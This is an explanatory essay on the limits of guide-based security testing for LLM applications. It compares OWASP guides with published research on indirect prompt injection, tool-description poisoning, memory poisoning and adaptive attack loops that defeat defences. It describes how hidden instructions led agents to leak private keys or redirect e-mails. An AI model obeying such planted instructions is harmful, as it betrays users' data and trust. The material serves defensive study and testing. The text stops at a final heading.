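# Critiques of Checklist-Driven AI Security Testing and Compliance Theater

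## How a guide-based security test of an AI application works

Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs) often hire security testers to attack those products before customers rely on them. Many testers work from a published guide or a list of known weaknesses. They record a result for each item and write a report, which the company shows to customers, its board and regulators. In checklist-driven testing, a fixed list of checks determines what is tested, how much effort goes into each part and what form the report takes. In open-ended testing, the tester chooses attacks and adapts them to how the system responds. One assessment can combine both.

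Critics argue that checklists produce false assurance, meaning more confidence in a system's security than the test evidence supports. Defenders think a common method is better than whatever each tester would improvise. Both positions depend on what testers attack, what the guides contain and what happens to results once recorded.

### What the tester attacks

An LLM application is a product built on a large language model, including its instructions, data sources, tools and permissions. For a customer-support chatbot, for example, the developer writes standing instructions for the model (the system prompt), connects a search function over help articles, and adds tools, such as one that looks up an order. When a customer writes, the application combines the system prompt, the message and any retrieved documents into a single text and sends it to the model, which returns text. If the returned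 text is formatted as a tool call, the application runs the tool.

This design is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The security firm AppSec Labs, in *Prompt Injection*, explains that a model cannot reliably tell instructions from content, so the surrounding application has to enforce the boundary. Older software has a related problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Current language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two.

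The attacker may be someone other than the application's user. In an example from *AI security testing*, a free online guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, someone files a support ticket that contains white text on a white background. A human agent would see nothing odd, but the hidden text tells the system to fetch the main database password and put it in the reply. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrive in data that the application reads on someone else's behalf. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Invicti, adds that attackers can hide instructions in images, audio or video, and that an injection that reaches an application's stored memory affects every later session that reads from it.

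A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a bomb. Prompt injection may involve only actions that the model would normally take. For example, a support assistant can legitimately issue refunds, and the harm comes from who requested the refund.

Both problems behave differently under test from an ordinary software flaw. An ordinary flaw usually sits in particular code, and once a programmer changes that code, a retest gives the same result every time. Attacks on a language model have no fixed wording, and a filter that catches one version may miss the next, so the AI Exchange advises testers to try synonyms, encodings and changed formatting. Models also tend to be nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. According to *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*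 (2026), the first post in a series by the security firm NVISO, test cases and suites built for deterministic software fail when testers apply them to AI.

Parts of an LLM application still behave like conventional software. If a payment service enforces a refund limit in its own code, a tester can check the limit without involving the model. The AI Exchange recommends this approach, in which testers send crafted tool calls directly to the access-control layer and see which ones get through. It warns that a control that exists only in the system prompt provides no enforcement against injection.

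### Choosing a guide

A testing guide is a published document that sets out what to check in an AI system and sometimes how to check it. One kind, a list of risks, names what can go wrong. Another, a test procedure, gives the steps for finding out whether a particular problem occurs in a given system. A third, a verification standard, states conditions a system must meet, each worded so that an assessor can mark it met or unmet. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance, produces all three kinds.

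The list of risks is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, now in a 2026 edition. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), in *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, presents it as a guide to the most critical risks, with attack scenarios and mitigations. Prompt injection ranks first. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the next two are sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means the application has more power to act than its job requires. Lower entries include data and model poisoning, misinformation and improper output handling. The tester must still decide what to type and what counts as a failure. Jannawar writes in a University of Washington thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, that the Top 10 defines the threats but no unified automated pipeline turns them into repeatable test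 cases. Security teams still use the list as a coverage checklist, according to Real Python's reference entry *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

The AI Testing Guide is closer to a procedure. OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* describes a methodology with four layers: application, model, data and infrastructure. Testers work through named tests, each with an identifier in the project's files, so they can cite the exact test in a report. For example, AITG-APP-01 covers prompt injection and AITG-APP-02 covers indirect prompt injection.

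The latest stable version of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, 1.0, contains 191 requirements in twelve chapters. One requirement is to "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule," which an assessor can check by looking at a configuration and a log. OWASP sorts the requirements into three levels, from a baseline for every AI system to controls for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. It recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production, and suggests that organizations use the standard in penetration tests, audits, and vendor evaluations during procurement.

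Governments also publish guides, such as the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which covers benchmarks, red teaming, and tests of both outputs and components. A company can therefore choose which guide to test against, unless a customer names one in the contract. One reason to name a guide is that SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two older compliance standards, do not cover vulnerabilities specific to LLMs, according to Jannawar.

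### From scope to buyer

Once they have a guide, the company and the tester agree on which parts of the application to test, with what access and for how many days. The AI Exchange asks testers to list every route by which outside text can reach the model, including retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other AI agents. It also asks them to test the model version, prompts, tools and permissions that customers will get, and to send attacks through the whole system, including its filters, instead of directly to the model. For AI agents and systems that retrieve documents, the guide says the tester should set a minimum coverage in advance and report whatever falls outside it as a finding.

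The tester then needs test cases, each of which is one check with a stated input or procedure and a stated condition for passing. For prompt injection, the AI Exchange has testers start with known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool, set aside any whose consequences the company would accept, and tailor the rest to the target. For example, a tester might try to get a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price the dealer never approved, or get an assistant with an e-mail tool to send out confidential data. The AI Exchange calls this tailoring "a creative process", and it is the part of the procedure that looks most like open-ended testing. A tester who skips it has a static attack set, a collection of attacks that nobody adapts to the target.

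A person, program or model must judge whether each attack succeeded. The AI Exchange favors pairing every input with an automatic detection. In one example, the tester asks the system for John's phone number, and any series of digits in the response counts as a hit. This check is easy to run, but it would wrongly flag an order number and miss a phone number written in words. For harmful output with no obvious pattern, the guide calls for a human or another model to judge it.

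Because outputs vary, the AI Exchange tells testers to run the test several times, and for AI agents it asks for reproduction rates instead of a single verdict. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts. Under the AI Exchange's procedure, a test fails if the company cannot accept the severity of the harm, given how likely the attack is. An attack that works and sets off an alert can still count as a pass if the company decides that its staff would respond fast enough. Readers therefore need the full report to know whether "passed" means that the attack did not work or that it worked and the company accepted the risk.

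The tester's report describes the vulnerabilities and the risk each one poses. The company makes fixes, and the tester retests. The result then goes to the buyer, sometimes as an attestation, which is a signed statement, letter or certificate stating that someone tested the system or that it meets a requirement. The buyer did not choose the scope or the attacks and may never see the individual results.

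### Security theater and compliance theater

In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer and physical security, defined security theater as measures that make people feel more secure without doing anything to improve their security. His examples included office guards who look at photo IDs and the National Guard troops who carried unloaded guns at American airports after the attacks of September 2001. He treated security as both a feeling and a reality, which don't always match. He also objected to defenses that copy the details of the last attack, because attackers can easily switch target or method.

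Schneier, who says he coined the term "security theater" in 2003, has said explicitly that an imperfect measure is not automatically theater. In a blog post during the COVID-19 pandemic, he described how easily a traveler could fake a test result for an airline, but argued that the flawed measures would still help. There is also a case for reassurance. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a report on one of his conference talks, points out that airport checkpoints before 2001 did little against hijackers, but that many people would not have flown without them.

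Compliance theater, a related idea, is activity that shows that an organization met a requirement while doing little to reduce the risk behind it. It is meant to satisfy an auditor, a regulator or a procurement office, not to make them feel safe. The idea owes a good deal to Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, whose book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) treated much auditing as ritual. He argued that auditors tend to examine an organization's records and internal controls more than its work. In his account, the organization learns to make itself easy to audit, and outsiders are reassured whether or not the work improved. Power did not conclude that auditing is worthless, and in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) he held that accounting and auditing "are not inherently value-subverting and may be value-enhancing."

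Under both definitions, an activity is theater only if it does little or nothing to reduce the risk. Anyone who calls an AI security test theater therefore needs evidence of which risks the test failed to reduce. Showing that the test had gaps, or that somebody used it in a sales presentation, isn't enough.

### What Feffer and colleagues charged

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) contains the most careful use of the word "theater" in AI testing. The paper examines red teaming, in which a group acts as an adversary to find a system's flaws. It covers six public cases, including Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and a mass public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON. It also surveys 104 research papers and reviews the comments that companies, academics and civil society groups sent to the US standards agency NIST.

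Red-teaming practice differed on almost every point examined. Some organizations ran a single round of attacks, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while developers in two cases described six or seven months of red teaming before release. Because sessions were short, some crowdworkers kept returning to the same area, where harmful outputs came easily, and left harder areas untouched. Organizations published specific examples of what the testers had found in only half of the cases. One released a full set of 38,961 attacks. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that everyone would reject, such as leaks of private data.

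All six cases revealed harmful behavior, and in each one red teaming found things that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. No company withheld its model as a result.

The paper's authors object to "gestures" toward red teaming, as public documents define it, "as a panacea for every possible risk", which they say "verge on security theater." They do not call red teaming itself theater. They allow that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors, and concede that they could not see all of that work. They also warn that if companies do not report what they found and fixed, red teaming could shrink to an "approval-stamping process", in which the only assurance buyers receive is that the exercise took place.

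Feffer and colleagues found red teaming too loosely structured, and they asked for public guidelines, minimum contents for reports, and a bank of questions for teams to answer before, during and after the work. Even companies with red-teaming experience had asked NIST for concrete guidance. But their paper also cites Wood and Duggan's 2000 warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one risks reducing what people share about possible vulnerabilities.

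This evidence is of limited use here because the six cases are from 2023 or earlier and the authors looked mainly at models, whereas a buyer purchases an application with data and tools attached. Later work tends to consider the whole system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's practice, describes AI red teaming as emulating real-world attacks on end-to-end systems, and acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field still focuses too narrowly on technical vulnerabilities in models.

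### A support assistant that passes 80 checks

Suppose a company sells online shops a support assistant that reads customer e-mail and can issue refunds. A prospective buyer wants evidence that the assistant is secure, so the company hires a tester for five days. The tester runs 80 checks from a published guide, each of them once, and the assistant passes them all.

The company can report that result truthfully. But anyone can e-mail the assistant, as often as they like and in any wording, and some senders will want money. The test also falls short of at least one guide's advice, since the AI Exchange calls for repeated runs.

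Critics would make three complaints about this kind of test. The checks lag behind attack research because they come from methods already written down, while a real thief can be an adaptive attacker, who changes method after seeing how the target or its defenses respond. The format rewards the tester for completing 80 boxes in five days, not for spending an afternoon on one unusual idea about refunds. And because the assistant's answers vary from run to run, passing each of the 80 checks once can give the buyer false assurance.

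Defenders of guide-based testing reply that a tester who is new to AI and follows a guide will at least try hiding instructions in an e-mail, which might not have occurred to them otherwise. They also argue that a buyer can use test reports to compare two rival assistants only if the testers did roughly the same things.

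## How written guides fall behind new attacks

Casey argues in *You can’t firewall a conversation* that attacks on AI "evolve faster than static test suites". He runs AI security at F5, which sells AI testing, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. But he also says that companies need automated tests against known vulnerabilities "just to establish a baseline". The delay in updating tests matters less if it is short or if old tests still catch new attacks.

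### From discovery to a report in use

Suppose a researcher finds a new way to make support assistants, like the one that passed 80 checks, issue refunds. The researcher writes it up, perhaps after giving the affected companies time to respond. The editors of a guide decide whether it deserves an entry and send a draft out for review. Somebody then has to turn the entry into a test case, and customers have to start naming the new edition in their contracts, before a tester runs the test. The company may show the resulting report to buyers for many months, while researchers keep publishing attacks that the tester never tried.

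Review takes up part of this time but has benefits. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes hundreds of contributors, thousands of comments, and reviewers from national cybersecurity agencies. The list covers AI agents, applications that plan and carry out several steps with tools.

Evidence from real incidents can add a further delay, because an attack has to happen and someone has to record it before it appears in the data. OWASP (2026) tested the expert rankings in its latest LLM list against thousands of incidents, but it did not rank risks by incident counts alone. Prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

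Contracts may also lag behind new attacks. ReversingLabs quotes Frank Balonis, security chief at the software company Kiteworks, who finds the AI Testing Guide's alignment with regulations useful for board conversations and customer questions. This could also keep an old edition in use, because someone has to amend any customer questionnaire that cites it.

### A simple model of the delay

Suppose a guide's editors stop accepting new material *d* months before release and publish a new edition every *T* months. The guide lacks the last *d* months of research on release day and the last *d* + *T* months just before the next edition. A tester who opens it at a random time between editions is missing *d* + *T*/2 months of research on average.

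The following example uses assumed values, not measurements. Let *d* be 6 and *T* be 12, and suppose that researchers publish two techniques a month that matter to the application. The average gap is then 12 months, so a tester who relies only on the guide misses 24 techniques on average, ranging from 12 on release day to 36 just before the next edition. If buyers then consult the test report evenly over a year, the average gap grows by six months and the average number of missing techniques rises to 36.

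In the same example, publishing quarterly instead of yearly cuts the guide's average gap from 12 months to 7.5. More frequent editions could shorten it further, but not below six months, because review takes that long.

The LLM Top 10 has been updated less often than in the example. TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025) dates the release of the 2025 edition to 17 November 2024, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project dates the 2026 edition to 3 August 2026, about 20 and a half months later. If *d* is still six, the average gap is about 16 months.

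The model gives every technique equal weight and assumes that the guide's existing tests would catch none of the new ones. Defenders dispute that assumption, so the 24 is better read as an upper limit on what a competent tester would miss than as an estimate.

### Three attacks and the dates of the guides

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools. A tool's provider runs an MCP server, which sends the application a description of what the tool does. The model reads the whole description to work out when and how to use the tool, but the user often sees only a short version.

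On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reported that a malicious server could hide instructions in its tool descriptions, an attack the security company called tool poisoning. In an experiment with the coding agent Cursor, a tool that supposedly added two numbers got the agent to send the user's private keys to the attacker. Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but its approval window did not show the keys. In a second experiment, a bogus tool's description made the agent redirect messages that it sent through a trusted e-mail tool. Invariant points out that the attack doesn't necessarily require the agent to run the bogus tool.

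Ten days later, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced an open-source scanner for the attack, which collects the descriptions from a user's MCP servers and looks for malicious instructions in them.

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information or instructions in an agent's stored memory. OWASP's document on threats to AI agents has an entry for this attack, quoted in a run2obtain slide deck under the label T1. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* dates the document's first release, with 15 threats, to February 2025. Version 1.1, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), came out that December.

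The 2026 case is a variant of tool poisoning. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a January 2026 paper that reported success rates of up to 84.2% for automated "implicit tool poisoning" across 12 LLM agents. This is the weakest of the three comparisons because the attack refines one that was already public and SkillSafe's account is secondhand.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes a dated test for memory poisoning in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026). The paper examines how well PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for attacking AI systems, handles several threats to agents.

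| Attack | Earliest dated public report | Latest OWASP list or threat document before it | Earliest dated OWASP entry | Earliest dated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool descriptions | 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs | Agent threats document, February 2025 | Top 10 for Agentic Applications, 9 December 2025 | 11 April 2025, MCP-Scan |
| Memory poisoning | No later than February 2025 | LLM Top 10, 17 November 2024 | Agent threats document, February 2025 | 15 June 2026, PyRIT evaluation by the Cloud Security Alliance |
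| Implicit tool poisoning | January 2026, paper cited by SkillSafe | Agent threats document 1.1 and Top 10 for Agentic Applications, December 2025 | No category of its own in the LLM Top 10 of 3 August 2026 | None in the AI Testing Guide, which dates from November 2025 |

For poisoned descriptions, just over eight months passed between the public report and a dated OWASP entry. The true gap may be shorter, because two other OWASP documents may predate the December list. One is the Top 10 for MCP, still in beta, which lists tool poisoning as MCP03:2025. The other is a guide to third-party MCP servers. Elevate's *OWASP Gen AI Security Project* discusses the guide and names the same attack among the risks. But a customer whose contract named only the LLM Top 10 would have waited 16 months for a new edition.

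OWASP named memory poisoning in its threats document. Nine months later, it released the AI Testing Guide, but none of the 32 test titles in OWASP's file list mentions agent memory, tool descriptions or MCP. The PyRIT evaluation came 16 months after the threats document, although other testers may well have had their own tests earlier. The table can't show how long OWASP took to notice the attack, because research on it may be older than OWASP's entry.

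### Whether the existing tests would have found them

Defenders of guides reply to the delay model, with good reason, that broad categories age much more slowly than examples of attacks, and the three cases support them. Invariant Labs itself described tool poisoning as a specialized form of indirect prompt injection, which guides already covered. Memory poisoning had a category by February 2025. Implicit tool poisoning fits under OWASP's beta entry for tool poisoning. It probably also fits under the December agent list, since Zealynx's *OWASP ASI02 Explained* says the list's tool misuse entry covers poisoned descriptions.

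A checklist's headings can be a poor guide to what it covers, though. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (Latent Breach, 2026) notes that the 2025 edition of the OWASP list dropped the category "Insecure Plugin Design". Less than five months later, Invariant reported its attack on what are, in effect, plugins. Prompt injection was still on the list, so a tester using that edition had a heading for the attack but no longer had one that pointed to tools.

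A category also has to lead testers to the right place. For indirect prompt injection, the OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to send attacks through whatever mechanism inserts untrusted data into the model's input. For agents, it says, this typically means tool outputs, such as text extracted from a user's PDF. A tester who follows that example literally will plant instructions in a PDF and never check a tool's description, which reaches the model by another path. The general rule could lead a tester to the description, but only if the tester treats it as untrusted, and according to Invariant, MCP's security model assumed that tool descriptions were trustworthy.

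Elsewhere on the same page, the AI Exchange recommends that testers of agents try tampered tools and attack MCP implementations. An experienced tester following that advice would probably find poisoned descriptions. But the page changes over time, so we can't tell from its current wording what a tester would have read in April 2025. The AI Testing Guide's tests for supply-chain tampering and "plugin boundary violations" are similarly open to interpretation.

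Whether a test detects memory poisoning depends mainly on how long the test runs. A tester who plants an instruction, checks the next answer and resets the application may conclude that the attack failed, even though it would have worked a day later. The AI Exchange now tells testers to pursue an attack goal across sessions, which would give them a chance of seeing the delayed effect. The 80 checks on the support assistant, each run once, would detect memory poisoning only if one of them included a later session.

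It is less clear whether MCP-Scan would catch implicit tool poisoning. It examines tool descriptions, where the malicious instructions are placed, but it may not recognize instructions that were generated automatically. The 84.2% success rate doesn't settle this, because it measures attacks on agents rather than evasion of scanners. Attackers who adapt their wording to a detector are a problem for any fixed test.

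In all three cases, a suitable category already existed or appeared before any dated test. For poisoned tool descriptions and memory poisoning, a tester who followed an older test literally could still miss the attack. A buyer who reads "tested for indirect prompt injection" in a report may not know whether anyone checked the tool descriptions, even if the statement is accurate under every edition of a guide.

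### Guides and scanners that keep changing

Not every guide is published in yearly editions. The AI Exchange is a web page that its editors can revise at any time. It also tells testers to collect current state-of-the-art attacks, rerun the test regularly, and reconsider the attacks as the field changes. A tester who does this isn't limited to attacks known when the editors wrote the page.

But revising a page continuously doesn't keep every part of it current. The AI Exchange has detailed advice on agents, but its popularity figures for testing tools are marked "as of 2024". Its procedure for evasion attacks, which alter inputs to make a model err, warns that testing tools often rely on published attacks and may not protect against new ones. OWASP calls its MCP list a "living document", and the list's roadmap still places it in beta testing.

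Scanners can change faster because their makers do not need hundreds of reviewers to agree. Invariant's ten days is impressive, but the same company found the attack and built the scanner, so it could start on the check before anyone else knew about the problem. Invariant's announcement gives no detection rate. The scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to Invariant, which some companies may not allow.

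MCP-Scan deals with another kind of delay that the model leaves out. An MCP server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it, a trick Invariant calls a "rug pull". The scanner stores a fingerprint of each description and reports any change. A test report doesn't track these changes, so if a provider alters a description the week after the test, the report is out of date even if nobody has discovered a new technique.

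There are also good reasons to keep old tests. The AI Exchange tells testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, so a product that fails one of these tests has a real problem. Developers can also bring back an old weakness by changing a prompt or a permission. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* turns known abuses of agents, including insecure memory handling, into tests that developers can run automatically after each change. However, these tests cover only abuses that somebody has already described. Automated tools have a similar limit. The Cloud Security Alliance calls PyRIT a "force multiplier" for testers, but not a full replacement for validating the whole agent system.

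Tests may stay useful longest if they check what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10, advises companies to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls around its access and actions. Microsoft's *MCP03* includes controls of this kind, such as using fixed versions of tools and allowing network connections only to approved destinations. A tester can check these controls without knowing the latest way to word an attack.

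Even so, the tester has to choose the right controls. Invariant's redirected e-mails went out through a trusted tool, so a rule about approved destinations might not have stopped them. A refund limit enforced by the payment service would not stop an attacker from collecting a hundred smaller refunds through the support assistant, so the tester would have to check for that separately.

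## Why fixed attack sets miss attackers who adapt

Even if the support assistant's tester had used a list of attacks updated that morning, the result could still have been misleading, because the developer can read the list too. A developer who knows the 80 checks can make the assistant pass by adding a filter that recognizes them or training the model to refuse them. An attacker, however, works on the finished product and changes each e-mail based on the assistant's response to the last one.

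Several research groups have measured how much adapting matters by comparing fixed or first-try attacks with attacks adjusted to the target. None studied a test that followed a guide and was done for a client. Their results apply directly to testers who replay known attacks, and less directly to guides with instructions to tailor attacks to the system, such as the OWASP AI Exchange's.

### How an attacker adapts

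Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. The attacker writes candidate attacks, tries them on the target and scores the results. The attacker then keeps the most promising attacks and uses them to decide what to try next.

A thief might send the support assistant five e-mails that ask for an undeserved refund in different ways. Four get a flat refusal, and the fifth gets a request for an order number. The thief has no money yet but knows which approach got further, and bases the next five e-mails on it. A person can do this by hand, or a program can do it by using one language model to write the e-mails and another to score them.

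A tester with a fixed set of attacks makes no such adjustments. If one of the attacks works, the tester has found a real weakness. But if they all fail, the tester has learned about the attacks that a particular attacker could arrive at through the loop, with the time and money available, only to the extent that the set resembles them. When a developer tunes the product until everything in the set fails, the set resembles them less, because many of the attacks within the attacker's reach may still work.

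### Twelve defenses under attack

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the defenses rely on prompting. For example, Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Another three train the model on examples of attacks, and four use a separate detector to flag suspicious text. The last two rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks. One of them, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure to do so as a sign of injection.

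The researchers used four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to find wording that makes the desired output more likely.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.
- Search keeps a pool of candidate attacks and has a language model rewrite the better ones.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

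For each defense, the researchers chose the attack families they thought most likely to work rather than trying them all. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, they report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Contestants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

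A more detailed breakdown in the paper's appendix shows that the result depends on the model behind the defense. The researchers used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does a job for a user while reading text that may contain an injection. Each cell below gives the success rate of a fixed attack, followed by that of the search attack.

| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
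|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B (a version of Llama trained to resist injection) | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than the headline figures suggest, but its results are also the clearest example of false assurance. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have seen it fail every time, with either defense or with none, while the search attack succeeded in 47% to 75% of the scenarios.

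However, the fixed attack in this table is a single template from AgentDojo. A tester with 80 varied checks would probably have found more, so the gap between a guide-based test and an adaptive attacker may well be smaller than the gap in the table.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defenses, because they followed each original paper's evaluation, with different benchmarks and definitions of success. They also left out defenses that set an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, such as CaMeL, because the attacks would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They think such defenses suit only a limited set of tasks. Because of this omission, the paper doesn't show that every kind of defense fails. The omission also fits the earlier advice to check what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it.

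People did better than the search program. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. That comparison favors the contestants, since it sets hundreds of people against one run of the program, but the best individual who tried all 29 also beat it, with 75%. A company that replaces a fixed list with an automated adaptive tool would therefore still miss some attacks that people find.

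### Training a product to pass

Three of the 12 defenses train a model on known attacks, so they show most directly what happens when a developer prepares for a test. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96% with their search attack, and they defeated StruQ, another of the three, in every case they tried. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

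The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model learns the particular examples without learning to resist attacks in general. They cite earlier work on image recognition, where training on attacks prepared in advance gave little protection against new ones. Training did help when the developers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, but only against the kinds of attack they included.

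An earlier paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), compares attacks designed for a particular defense with attacks that ignore it. It used 100 cases from a public benchmark and agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. It tested eight defenses on the Vicuna agent and six on the Llama agent, which the other two didn't suit. Without any defense, the benchmark's attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. One defense, which trained the model on examples of injections it had resisted, cut the Vicuna figure to 12%. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the success rate rose above 50% for every combination of agent and defense.

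One of the eight defenses was a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish that some attack programs produce. Attacks optimized without regard to the filter succeeded 24% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 22% against the Llama agent. When the researchers also optimized the attacks to get past the filter, the rates rose to 76% and 61%. Running a sophisticated attack program is therefore not enough to make a test adaptive, which matters for testers who run a guide's recommended automated tool with its default settings.

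Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model, the defense and the prompts. Someone e-mailing a support assistant would not have that access. They also attacked each defense separately and acknowledge that several defenses together might be harder to beat.

Published guides give vendors the same opportunity to prepare. This doesn't require cheating, because an ordinary retest repeats checks the vendor has already seen. A good result is meaningful if the vendor fixed the underlying weakness, but the vendor could get the same result by only teaching the model or a filter to recognize those inputs. The experiments don't show how often this happens. A tester could check for it by including attacks in the retest that the vendor hasn't seen.

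### Government tests with new attacks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, ran an experiment closer to ordinary testing. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 and updated that December, describes tests of an agent based on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Agent hijacking" is CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

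AgentDojo's existing attacks had little success, and the upgraded model resisted them much better than its predecessor had. CAISI then organized a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The teams developed new attacks on a random subset of tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment and tested them on held-out Workspace tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three environments, which simulate travel booking, Slack and banking.

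CAISI's new attacks were also fixed by the time it ran the final test. They did well because the teams had developed them against this particular model, whereas the old attacks were already public. A fixed set can be a demanding test if someone has recently written it for the target. It becomes less useful as developers learn to block its attacks, even if no guide has gone out of date.

Of all the experiments, this one provides the best evidence of what a guide-based test might miss, because it compares a public test set with skilled people's attacks on the same agent. But those people came from two government institutes, and a five-day commercial engagement might not produce attacks as good. A competent tester using a guide might also have modified AgentDojo's attacks instead of running them unchanged.

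CAISI also found that repeating the same attacks 25 times for each of five malicious tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. This complicates the case against fixed sets, because an adaptive attacker also makes many attempts, and some of the attacker's success might come from repetition alone.

### Separating adaptation from repetition

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, wrote 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job such as drafting replies to support tickets or reviewing expenses. A second model attacks it for up to 15 rounds. The attacker has a record of its earlier attempts, the replies and the scoring program's feedback, while the defender starts each round afresh, like a support assistant that treats every e-mail as a new conversation.

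Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender, in a total of 945 contests. When Jain and colleagues counted only the first round, attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defender. When they counted all 15 rounds, with the same scenarios and scoring, attackers succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time. These figures come from the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, and a later version of the paper revises the second range to 7.9% to 16.8%.

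The later version also reports that attackers had won 3 of the 945 contests after one round, 35 after three, 85 after ten and 108 after fifteen. The number was still rising when the experiment stopped, so more rounds would probably have produced more wins.

To compare adaptation with repetition, the researchers ran three of the scenarios with two kinds of attacker. Both had 15 attempts, but only one could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The attacker with that history won 13 of 36 contests, and the attacker without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are debatable because the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 to 0 is still a large difference. The samples are small, and winning 0 of 36 is consistent with a true win rate of nearly 10%.

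CAISI did find that repetition alone helps. The results probably differ because CAISI repeated attacks that already worked more than half the time on average, whereas the attackers in this experiment started with almost no working attacks and had to find them.

A model wrote a new opening attack each time, and an attacker with 15 rounds may use the first one to see how the target reacts. The first-round figure therefore doesn't measure how well a fixed attack set works, and we can't infer from the experiment how many of the 80 checks the support assistant would have failed. The results do suggest that running each check once, without following up on the replies, misses most of what a patient attacker would find.

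The averages also combine jobs with very different results. In the scenario most like the support assistant, the attacker controls one support ticket and tries to get a forbidden referral code into a drafted reply. Attackers succeeded in 30 of 45 contests, although the scoring counted replies to the attacker's own ticket, which might do little harm. Under the main scoring rule, attackers had no successes in six of the 21 scenarios.

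### Whether ordinary attackers would get this far

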